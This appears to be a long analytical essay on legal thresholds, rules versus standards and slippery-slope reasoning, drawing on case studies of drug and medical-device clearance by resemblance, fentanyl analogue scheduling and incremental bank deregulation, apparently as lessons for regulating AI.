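Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100, but only for loans that ran for five years or more, so a 59-month loan was exempt. A gas company challenged the law and won, because a majority of the court held that the exemption denied it equal protection. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He wrote that everyone accepts a legal distinction between night and day or between childhood and maturity, so the law has to mark the change somewhere. Any particular point looks arbitrary if that need is ignored, and could as well be a little to one side. Holmes would have accepted the legislature's choice unless it was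 "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Justice Louis Brandeis, also dissenting, listed cases in which the court had upheld similar lines. One law required fire inspections in hotels with 50 rooms but not in hotels with 49. Another made mines provide a washroom if 20 employees asked for one, but not if 19 did. Brandeis conceded that the Kentucky statute would sometimes be unjust wherever the line was, but thought that an occasional injustice did not make it arbitrary. He also noted that Kentucky's legislators had argued over whether to put the line at three years or five, and that the company that had sued would have been taxed either way because its bonds ran for thirty years.

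That point applies well beyond mortgages. People close to a line have a real grievance that it is arbitrary. For anyone far past it, the exact position makes no difference, so they are really objecting to having any line at all. But the dissenters lost in 1928, so *Louisville Gas* also shows that a court may strike down a line if the government can't persuade it that the two sides really differ.

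Lines also create a practical problem because they give people a reason to stay just below them. A lender in Kentucky could avoid the tax by writing a loan for 59 months. Brandeis described an Illinois inheritance tax that took 3% of a legacy of $10,000 but 4% of the whole of a legacy of $10,001, so an heir left one dollar more ended up $99.04 poorer. Governments can reduce this incentive by raising duties gradually. Oklahoma's mortgage tax started at 2 cents per $100 for loans of less than two years and rose in stages to 10 cents for loans of five years or more, so there was much less to gain from staying just below any one stage.

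A line can also go out of date. Minnesota set its own mortgage line at five years in 1913 and moved it to five years and 60 days in 1921, so legislatures can change a number when they see a reason to. But eight years between revisions is tolerable only if what they are measuring changes slowly, and AI capabilities are changing fast.

### Rules and standards

Holmes mentioned that judges can let the line emerge gradually, case by case, instead of fixing a point in advance. Legal scholars describe this as a choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

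Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Officials work out what a rule allows before people act, whereas a court or agency works out much of what a standard allows afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for the officials who judge a case and for the people who have to guess what those officials will decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

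Whether a rule or a standard is better depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten hours to apply. The rule saves work once there are more than 100 cases. There are millions of drivers, so speed limits are worth writing. A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and their models differ in ways that are hard to foresee, which favors a standard. A standard is also better if the only available number is a poor proxy for the risk, is easy to manipulate, or will soon be obsolete.

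Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule with many exceptions can fit the facts closely, and a court can apply a standard crudely. A speed limit that varies with the weather and the time of day is still a rule. A regulator who finds that a numerical threshold covers too many harmless products can therefore refine the threshold before abandoning it.

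Standards have a weakness that bears directly on the four conditions. If a court decides what was reasonable only after the harm, the public depends on the harm being visible and repairable. Where it may be neither, officials have to apply the standard before a product goes on sale, and they need some way to choose which products to examine. They can use a numerical threshold to make that choice and leave the question of safety to the review. A product wrongly caught by the threshold then gets an unnecessary review instead of a ban.

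Judging case by case can also bring back the original problem. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how judges extend a vague rule from A to B, then to C, then to D, when they would never have gone directly from A to D. Colleagues and critics let each decision pass because it is close to the precedents, but they would scrutinize one that was far from them. The same can happen with a standard such as "substantially similar to an approved product" if officials can keep changing which approved product they use for comparison.

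### The slippery slope

Opponents of regulation also argue from small steps. They may accept that a modest rule is harmless but oppose it because they expect it to lead to a severe one. Unlike the sorites, this slippery-slope argument is a prediction about what people will do, so it can be correct even if there is a good place to stop. Volokh says the question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, not whether someone could.

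Volokh's main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He sets out six ways this could happen. Registration might change people's attitudes to gun ownership, for instance, or give supporters of gun control political momentum. He finds only two fairly plausible: a register would make confiscation easier by showing the police which houses to search, and it might give them the legal grounds to search those houses. So a slippery-slope argument can survive scrutiny, but only if it specifies a mechanism that people can examine. Volokh concludes that we can neither dismiss such arguments as paranoid nor accept them uncritically, and says that the subject badly needs empirical research.

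He quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope from restricting cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. By July 2000 the same commission had banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The order of events does not show that the first measure helped cause the second, since opinion about smoking might have shifted enough to produce the ban anyway.

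Long chains of prediction are weaker than they sound. If a slippery slope has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the one before, the chance of reaching the last is about 33%. Someone who says that reporting duties for the largest AI developers will end in licences for hobbyists should be able to explain how. One possible mechanism is Volokh's point that a new agency creates employees with an interest in its growth. Critics of the continuity argument must likewise explain how exempting one model will lead to exempting a dangerous one. They have a plausible mechanism, because officials have to justify what they do, and an official who has excused one product for resembling the last has supplied the argument for excusing the next. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in law and policy, treats them first of all as chains of arguments.

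## What happened when drugs and medical devices were judged by likeness to earlier ones?

In American medicine, resemblance to an earlier product has often determined how closely anyone examines a new one. The people who relied on it were usually right that the two products were alike, but misjudged the one way they differed or how safe the earlier product had been.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, worked very well against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked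 the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments.

The solvent, diethylene glycol, is a poison normally used as antifreeze. Medical journals had already reported that it could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the new medicine was lethal. Massengill ran none, and the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require any. The change looked ordinary because the active ingredient, sulfanilamide, was the same as in the tablets. Experience with the tablets was good evidence about that ingredient but not about the solvent.

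More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* reports 105 deaths. A Mississippi doctor who lost six patients wrote that a medicine he had used for years "suddenly had become a deadly poison in its newest and most modern form".

The first shipments of the drug left in early September, and the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Tulsa on October 11. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found out three days later and assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the drug. They went through sales slips one by one, and an inspector in South Carolina found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it according to custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed, and those six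 gallons had caused all the deaths.

The FDA could seize Massengill's medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the company had broken labelling rules. If the company had called it a "solution", it would have broken no law. The firm's owner said that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", which was a defensible claim under the 1906 Act.

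According to an FDA history, a bill to replace that Act had been stuck in Congress for five years. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people since it went on sale some years earlier. But it took the elixir to get the bill through Congress. On June 25, 1938, President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Ballentine credits the Act with sparing the United States a disaster like the one thalidomide caused in Germany and England 25 years later.

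### How a medical device inherits its clearance

Most medical devices reached the American market without any review until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. That law sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. Congress intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to show, normally with clinical evidence, that the device is safe and effective. Most Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA itself had requested, explains how it works:

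1. At least 90 days before it starts selling, the manufacturer notifies the FDA and names a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market.
2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use.
3. If they also have the same technological characteristics, the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" and clears it for sale.
4. If the materials, design or energy source have changed significantly, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA may ask for clinical data at this stage. It clears nearly all of the devices that reach it.

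A device that fails goes into Class III, and its maker must seek premarket approval or ask the FDA to reclassify it.

At first the predicate had to be a device from before the 1976 law. In 1990 Congress also allowed manufacturers to use later devices, including ones the FDA had cleared by the same route. A device could then rely on one cleared in 2005, which relied on one cleared in 1995, and so on back to one on sale in 1976. That original device might never have been tested either. When the FDA classified the older devices, its advisory panels considered the risks of each type but did not assess individual products.

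Clearance therefore means only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, as the FDA and the Supreme Court both accept. The FDA checks premise 1, that the new product differs little from the old one, but largely assumes premise 2, that the old one needed no closer look. The FDA also approves generic drugs by comparison, but the original drugs have been through clinical trials.

The practical case for the route is strong. In the 2000s, manufacturers made around 3,500 submissions a year through it, compared with 20 to 40 applications for premarket approval. If every cleared device had needed full approval, the FDA would have had to do roughly a hundred times as many of its most demanding reviews, many of them for products that barely differed from ones doctors already knew well.

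### The DePuy hip

The ASR XL, made by DePuy, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, the high-risk class, but Congress had let some Class III devices use the 510(k) route only until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to draw up a schedule for making these decisions. At the end of 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still use the 510(k) route.

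*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's predicates, their predicates and so on. The family tree went back more than five decades and contained 95 devices. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), it ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

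That history did not prevent clearance, because a device that its manufacturer withdrew voluntarily can still serve as a predicate if the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found that it violated the law.

The comparison was also weak because DePuy had matched the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball to earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". A manufacturer that can compare each feature with a different earlier device may end up with a product that resembles none of them as a whole.

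In September 2008, two months after DePuy's hip implant was cleared in the United States, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery at a high rate. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% needed it within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg warned that patients might face a second, third or fourth operation and that metal from the implants could enter the blood, with unknown effects.

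Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because a difference appeared in the Australian registry after nine months. But a trial could also have missed it. The failure rate grew much worse with time, so a short trial would have recorded only the early failures, and most trials follow far fewer patients than a registry does. Even a weak signal, though, would have given the FDA more evidence than it had.

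According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, a final order in February 2016 required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to stop selling them until they obtained premarket approval. Congress had intended 40 years earlier to require this approval for high-risk devices.

### Vaginal mesh

Pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder or another organ sags into the vagina, affects about half of women who have given birth. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue, but the prolapse comes back in up to 30% of cases, so from the 1990s many reinforced the repair with synthetic mesh. Companies brought out dozens of mesh products.

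Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced the clearance of 61 of these devices to two earlier products: Mersilene, a mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954, and the ProteGen Sling, cleared in 1996 for its likeness to Mersilene. As *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out, nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. In guidance from 1999, the FDA asked manufacturers how much force a mesh could take before it tore or burst, but not how it held up under repeated strain. Little was known at the time about what the pelvic floor demands of an implant.

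Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in any of the 61 submissions. For products that researchers later tested in randomised trials, the first results came out a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

Later trials had mixed results. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes one with 389 women in which the operation succeeded after a year for 61% of those who received mesh and 35% of those who did not. But the women with mesh had more bleeding and bladder injuries. A 2016 review of the trials found that mesh made repeat surgery for prolapse less common but more than doubled repeat surgery for any pelvic floor problem, including complications of the mesh itself. About 8% of women with mesh had another operation because it had become exposed. The mesh held tissue in place, as the earlier hernia mesh had, but comparing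 the materials and strength of the two could not have revealed its main drawbacks.

The FDA issued a warning about surgical mesh in 2008, after more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. In 2012 it sent manufacturers 119 orders to study the safety of mesh that was already on the market. Manufacturers responded to 79 of the orders by no longer selling the device, and to another 26 by changing its approved uses so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. The orders removed many doubtful products from sale, but women who already had the mesh implanted learned little about their own risks. In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for prolapse into Class III.

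### What the recall figures show

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) route was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It also thought that adjustments could not make the route do so as long as devices were judged by their equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing the route for Class II devices once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better, but Congress and the FDA have kept it.

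The same committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, reasoning that doctors' continued use of older devices provided at least some confidence in them. But it also found that the available data on devices after they went on sale were too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, which weakens that reassurance.

Hall (2011), in *A Delicate Balance*, defended the 510(k) route before a Senate committee. Hall, a law professor who also advised a coalition of 510(k) manufacturers, examined every Class I recall from 2005 to 2009. These are the most serious recalls, for faults that could badly injure or kill someone. He found that about 0.45% of 510(k) submissions led to one. More than half of all Class I recalls had causes that arose after the device went on sale, such as a manufacturing mistake, which no review beforehand could have prevented. Recalls for faults that a review might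 have caught followed 0.22% of submissions.

Critics used recalls from the same years to argue the opposite. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* reported that 71% of 113 high-risk recalls were of devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Both findings can be true, because a route that handles nearly all reviewed devices will account for most of the recalls even if each device is fairly safe.

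Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers issued Class I recalls for 0.8% of them, compared with 5.2% of the 310 devices with premarket approval. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards, so the difference doesn't mean that lighter review makes devices safer.

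The defenders are right that very few cleared devices face the most serious (Class I) recalls, but counting only those recalls misses the two best-known failures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the DePuy hip in the middle category of recalls and gives the cause as "Device Design". Hall had left that category out because he thought it covered remote or minor risks. He named orthopaedics and gynaecology among the fields with remarkably few Class I recalls, although critics had cited devices from those fields as evidence against the clearance route.

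The recall rate is much higher on a broader measure. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) counted Class I and Class II recalls together and found that manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of 35,176 cleared devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found the same rate, for recalls of every class, among 45,182 devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. Many of those faults were minor, so 11.4% overstates the danger, just as 0.8% understates it. Neither figure accounts for how many patients received each device, so a faulty hip implanted in thousands of people counts the same as a faulty device that hardly anyone bought.

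The more useful evidence compares cleared devices with one another, which can show whether the choice of predicate matters. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had faced a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to face one themselves as similar devices with other predicates. Everhart and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. These are correlations, and they may arise because some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are harder to make safely. But they are also what we would expect if devices inherit faults from their predicates.

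Everhart and colleagues also found slightly more recalls when a device relied on a newer predicate. The newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average. The data that showed the DePuy hip was failing covered five years, so a manufacturer could have based a new hip on a similar one before most of the evidence against it was available.

Even after the FDA grants a device premarket approval, the manufacturer can change it step by step through supplements, often with little or no clinical evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50, and note that the result may be essentially a different product. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead for implanted heart devices, reached the market through a supplement, and the FDA's database lists its recall under the original device's approval.

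### Change control plans for AI devices

This problem arises more often with software. A company that sells an AI program for reading scans may want to retrain it several times a year, and under the ordinary rules each significant change to a cleared device requires a new application. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer states which modifications it intends to make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the company can then make the approved changes without a separate authorisation for each one.

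The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the newer version covers the 510(k) route, premarket approval and the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device without a predicate. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application. It is advisory, and the law firm Knobbe quotes the FDA's standard statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

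A plan like this can avoid the main fault of a predicate chain because the FDA considers a series of changes together and can ask how far they might take the device from the version it reviewed. Much depends on how tightly the plan limits those changes and on whether the manufacturer has chosen the right tests. Massengill tested its elixir for taste and smell, but not for toxicity. The large recall studies mostly cover devices that the FDA cleared before 2024, so they can't show whether these plans work.

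### Fentanyl analogues

A device manufacturer benefits from showing that its product is like an older one, but someone who sells a new opioid benefits if it differs from every drug on the banned list.

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic painkiller, is in Schedule II because hospitals use it. Until 2018, Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) generally added substances to the schedules by name. If a chemist slightly altered a listed molecule, the new substance was not on any schedule, even if it affected users in much the same way.

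Congress tried to close the gap with the Analogue Act of 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the law treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and is similar in effect or chemical composition to a drug in Schedule I or II. The law applies the principle that like cases deserve like treatment in favor of control. It also holds up well against a series of small changes, because a court compares the new substance with a drug already on the schedules, not with the last variant sold.

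The drawback of the analogue rule is that "similar" is a standard, in Kaplow's sense, which a court applies after the sale. Prosecutors have to prove the resemblance, and the seller can dispute it. The DEA has said that the analogue rule may be a less effective way to control a substance in practice than naming it in a schedule.

It is hard to say how much harm the gap caused. In *Cornyn-Supported HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law* (2025), Senator John Cornyn blames illicit fentanyl for hundreds of thousands of deaths. But that number includes deaths from fentanyl itself, which was already a controlled drug, so it greatly overstates how many deaths better control of analogues could have prevented.

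In February 2018 the DEA, which had been naming substances one at a time, temporarily placed a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I and defined the class by chemical structure. The class contains thousands of substances, and nobody knows what many of them do. Without that information, the DEA appears to have been unable to make the ban permanent through its usual process, so Congress extended the temporary order several times.

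U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act, made the ban permanent that July. It lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and places any substance that results from one or more of them in Schedule I, unless another provision already covers it. The government may publish a list of examples, but a substance missing from that list is still illegal. A seller can no longer make one of the listed changes and escape control until the DEA notices.

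Critics object that structure is a poor proxy for danger. The class may include substances that have no effect on the body, and it leaves out dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or differ from it by a change outside the five. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* disputes the claim that analogues are more dangerous than fentanyl, since some are stronger and others weaker. A 2019 bill would instead have defined the class by how a drug acts in the body. That definition is closer to the harm, but a substance has to be tested before anyone can know whether the law covers it.

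Errors of this kind can lead to long prison sentences. Trafficking in large amounts of these substances carries mandatory minimum sentences, which President Trump described as at least ten years in prison. Some critics fear that prosecutors will charge people for analogues they did not know they had. Other bills would have created a fast way to remove a substance from Schedule I if it turned out to pose little risk, but the HALT Act has none, so the DEA has to use its ordinary procedure. The Act does make research easier by simplifying registration for some scientists who study Schedule I drugs.

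It is also unclear how much the Act will achieve. FEDagent's *HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law as DEA Updates on Drug Seizures* notes that the class had already been in Schedule I provisionally for seven years. Permanent scheduling gives prosecutors certainty, but most of any deterrent effect that class-wide control has on sellers should have appeared before 2025.

### Which of the four conditions failed

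For Elixir Sulfanilamide, the third and fourth conditions failed. A single change made a medicine poisonous, and although the FDA recovered almost 98% of the stock, it could not reverse the deaths. The first condition held, at least in a narrow sense, because reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association within about six weeks, before Massengill had moved on to another version. Those early reports are why the toll was not far higher. The baseline was not the problem, because there was only one step.

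With hips and mesh, the first, second and fourth conditions failed together. Harm took years to become clear, and by then manufacturers could already have used the device as a predicate for new ones. Each device was compared with a recent relative, so nobody had to check whether the original was any good. As Ardaugh and colleagues wrote of the DePuy hip, "implanted body parts cannot be recalled as easily" as other products. It is less certain that the third condition failed. The hip's new combination of features may have made it worse, but its predecessors had high failure rates without that combination. Most cleared devices are easier to stop using than a hip, which helps explain why the same procedure has caused much less trouble with them.

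Fentanyl analogues fail the third condition most clearly, since a small change to the molecule can produce a stronger drug or an inactive one. They also fail the first, because a new variant can reach users before anyone has studied it, and the fourth, because an overdose can be fatal. The 1986 Analogue Act set a fixed baseline, but courts could apply it only one case at a time. Class-wide control removes that delay but creates its own reversibility problem. If a banned substance proves harmless, the DEA can eventually take it off the schedule, but by then someone may have spent years in prison for selling it.

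## What happened when banks changed their business and grew step by step?

American banks became dealers in derivatives through many small approvals, and no rule required a regulator to review those approvals together. Fast-growing banks did face stricter rules once their assets passed a set threshold. But Congress raised that threshold in 2018, and the stricter rules reached Silicon Valley Bank too late to make much difference.

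### Letters from the Comptroller

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on the price of something else, such as a share index or a barrel of oil. In an equity swap, an investor might agree to pay a bank 5% interest on $10 million for a year and receive whatever a share index earns on the same sum. If the index gains 8%, the bank owes the investor a net $300,000. A cautious bank signs the opposite contract with someone else at the same time, so it collects $300,000 from one customer and passes it to the other. Its main risk is then that a customer won't pay what they owe, as it is for an ordinary lender.

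National banks, which hold federal charters, may do only what federal law allows. The National Bank Act of 1863 lets them carry on "the business of banking" but doesn't define the phrase, so their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has much say in what it covers. A bank that wanted to try something new could ask the OCC for an interpretive letter saying that the law allowed it. *The Quiet Metamorphosis* (Omarova, 2009) examines the letters on derivatives from the mid-1980s to the end of 2008.

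The OCC compared swaps to traditional banking, in which savers and borrowers exchange payments with a bank instead of with one another. Customers in a swap also exchange payments with the bank, so the OCC concluded that dealing in swaps for customers could be a "modern form of traditional bank financial intermediation".

Each approval then supported the next. In 1994 the OCC allowed banks to deal in swaps tied to share indices and to hedge them with other contracts that settled in cash. The OCC (2000) later let banks hold the shares themselves as a hedge if they got its approval first. In a 2002 letter, the OCC wrote that its analysis of shares resembled its earlier analysis of commodities in several respects. In another letter, it allowed a bank to hedge with baskets of shares that did not exactly match the index.

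The range of prices and indices that a contract could follow also grew. OCC's *Interpretive Letter #937* (2002) approved contracts based on electricity prices, after the bank had compared them to interest rates. *Interpretive Letter #1101* (2008) approved contracts based on indices of natural catastrophes. This resembles the gradual drift that Volokh describes in judges' rulings.

According to the summary in Legal History Blog's *Omarova on How Derivatives Changed the 'Business of Banking'* (2009), Omarova thinks the OCC ended up treating every kind of financial intermediation, and dealing in every kind of financial risk, as banking. In her view, routine and often obscure decisions let the largest banks turn from conservative lenders into wholesale dealers in risk. Omarova also argues that the letters kept an obsolete statute in force, because Congress was under less pressure to write a new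 law when banks could get what they wanted under the old one.

Most of the letters are easy to defend individually. The catastrophe contracts had to be perfectly matched, so a hurricane alone would not cause the bank a loss. Congress had also given the OCC considerable discretion, and in 1995 the Supreme Court confirmed that banking was not limited to the activities listed in the Act. But a bank with thousands of matched contracts relies on thousands of promises to pay, and a letter about one kind of contract was poorly suited to deciding how many were too many. Examiners could raise that question in their ordinary work, but nothing required the OCC to review the letters as a whole. The OCC had no cumulation rule like those that some merger laws apply to small purchases.

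In 1995 the OCC let banks buy and sell copper because trading in copper was becoming "increasingly similar" to trading in gold and silver. It took 21 years to reverse that decision for industrial metals. In derivatives, it has mostly continued to expand what banks may do. Cleary Gottlieb (2020), a law firm, welcomed an OCC proposal to allow contracts on "any" underlying asset, which would reduce the need for a new letter each time. In a 2025 letter on crypto-assets, the OCC cited letters from 1986 and 1993 and listed the factors it considers, including whether an activity is the "functional equivalent" or a "logical outgrowth" of a recognised banking activity. An activity can pass that test by growing out of one that was itself approved as an outgrowth, so the baseline moves with every approval.

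### A limit that rose from 5% to 25%

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the companies that own banks, let those companies expand into securities more openly. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from underwriting, which means buying newly issued shares and bonds to resell them. Section 20 barred banks from affiliating with any firm "engaged principally" in underwriting, but did not define how much underwriting that meant.

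In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's sister company could earn up to 5% of its revenue from underwriting and dealing in securities that the bank itself could not handle. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in December 1996, when it cited its experience of supervising these companies and developments in the securities markets (Federal Reserve, 1996).

Because the limit was a share of revenue, raising it greatly reduced the other revenue a company needed. To earn $25 million from restricted securities, a company needed $475 million of other revenue under the 5% limit, $225 million at 10%, and only $75 million at 25%. Banks could supply much of that other revenue by moving unrestricted business, such as trading in government bonds, into the same company.

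The Fed announced each limit in advance, and the Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) gave its reasons in public. The Fed could also argue that a company that earned 75% of its revenue elsewhere was still not "principally" an underwriter. But the same argument would have justified a limit of 30%, and only nine years earlier the Fed had judged 5% to be the right limit. Congress repealed section 20 in 1999. Defenders of the repeal say that it made little difference because regulators had already allowed most of what it legalised. That is a reasonable defence of Congress, but it also means that regulators had made the main decisions earlier, in smaller steps.

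### The inquiry of 1998 and the Act of 2000

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, tried to look at the derivatives market as a whole. It published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), named for contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. The CFTC asked whether its existing approach still suited a market that had grown and changed, but it proposed no rules.

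Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) responded the same day in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, expressing "grave concerns" and questioning whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan was chairman of the Fed, and Arthur Levitt headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on Clinton-era White House documents released later, the dispute escalated shortly after the regulators met in April.

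Their objection was mainly about legal certainty. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC suggested that swaps were a kind of future, a company losing money on a swap might ask a court to declare it void. Summers said in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the inquiry worried everyone with an interest in the market. He added that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions, able to look after themselves. Only that last point resembles the continuity argument, since it assumes that what had been true of the parties would stay true as the market grew.

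The Treasury asked Congress to restrain the CFTC. *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Born, 1998) urged senators to be very careful, because the proposal would prevent the agency from acting. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with large derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed arranged for its creditors to rescue it. By early 2000, a U.S. Senate committee was considering the unanimous findings of a working group of the main financial regulators. In December, despite the warning from the fund's near-collapse, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The Act put most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties beyond the CFTC's reach and sharply limited what the SEC could do about them.

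The face value of outstanding private derivatives worldwide grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion by June 2008, or about 30% a year. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, as the swap on $10 million shows, but the sevenfold rise indicates roughly how much the market had changed since Congress last looked at it.

### How far did derivatives cause the crisis?

The worst failure was at American International Group (AIG), an insurer. AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a loan or bond is not repaid, on about $79 billion of complex securities, many of them built from risky mortgages. It had set aside very little to cover losses. As the securities fell in value, the contracts required AIG to post cash as collateral, and when rating agencies downgraded the company in September 2008, it immediately owed much more. The government intervened the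 next day and eventually committed about $182 billion.

AIG was not a national bank, so the OCC's letters had not authorised its swaps. The Act of 2000 is more closely connected to them, because it stopped federal regulators from setting rules for such contracts. But nobody knows whether the CFTC's inquiry would have led to rules covering credit default swaps, which were a small, new product in 1998.

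Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish what had gone wrong, and in January 2011 its ten members split six to four. The majority called the Act of 2000 a key turning point and concluded that private derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis in three ways. Credit default swaps had encouraged investors to buy mortgage securities by making them seem insured. Other derivatives had let people bet on the same mortgages many times over, which multiplied the losses. When the panic came, nobody could tell which firms were exposed to which, so firms stopped trusting one another.

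Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble. They thought it was too simple to blame the crisis on weak regulation, because European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy for the spread of bad mortgages. He wrote that the commission had found no evidence that derivatives spread the crisis from firm to firm, and he thought AIG was an outlier. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, traders settled the credit default swaps on its debt within weeks by exchanging about $5.2 billion, a modest sum for a market of that size.

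The dissents make it hard to argue that derivatives were the main cause. Bad mortgages and heavy borrowing would have done great damage without them. But the dissenters don't show that the approvals were sound, and AIG alone led to one of the largest rescues in American history. The case for a broader review in 1998 rests on how little regulators knew about such a fast-growing market. They could have learned more through an inquiry, which would have required few resources.

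### Assets as a trigger

After the crisis, Congress set a clear trigger for stricter bank supervision. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter standards, such as passing stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Assets are a proxy for the risk a bank poses. They are easy to count, and a large bank's failure does more harm than a small one's, but two banks of the same size can pose very different risks.

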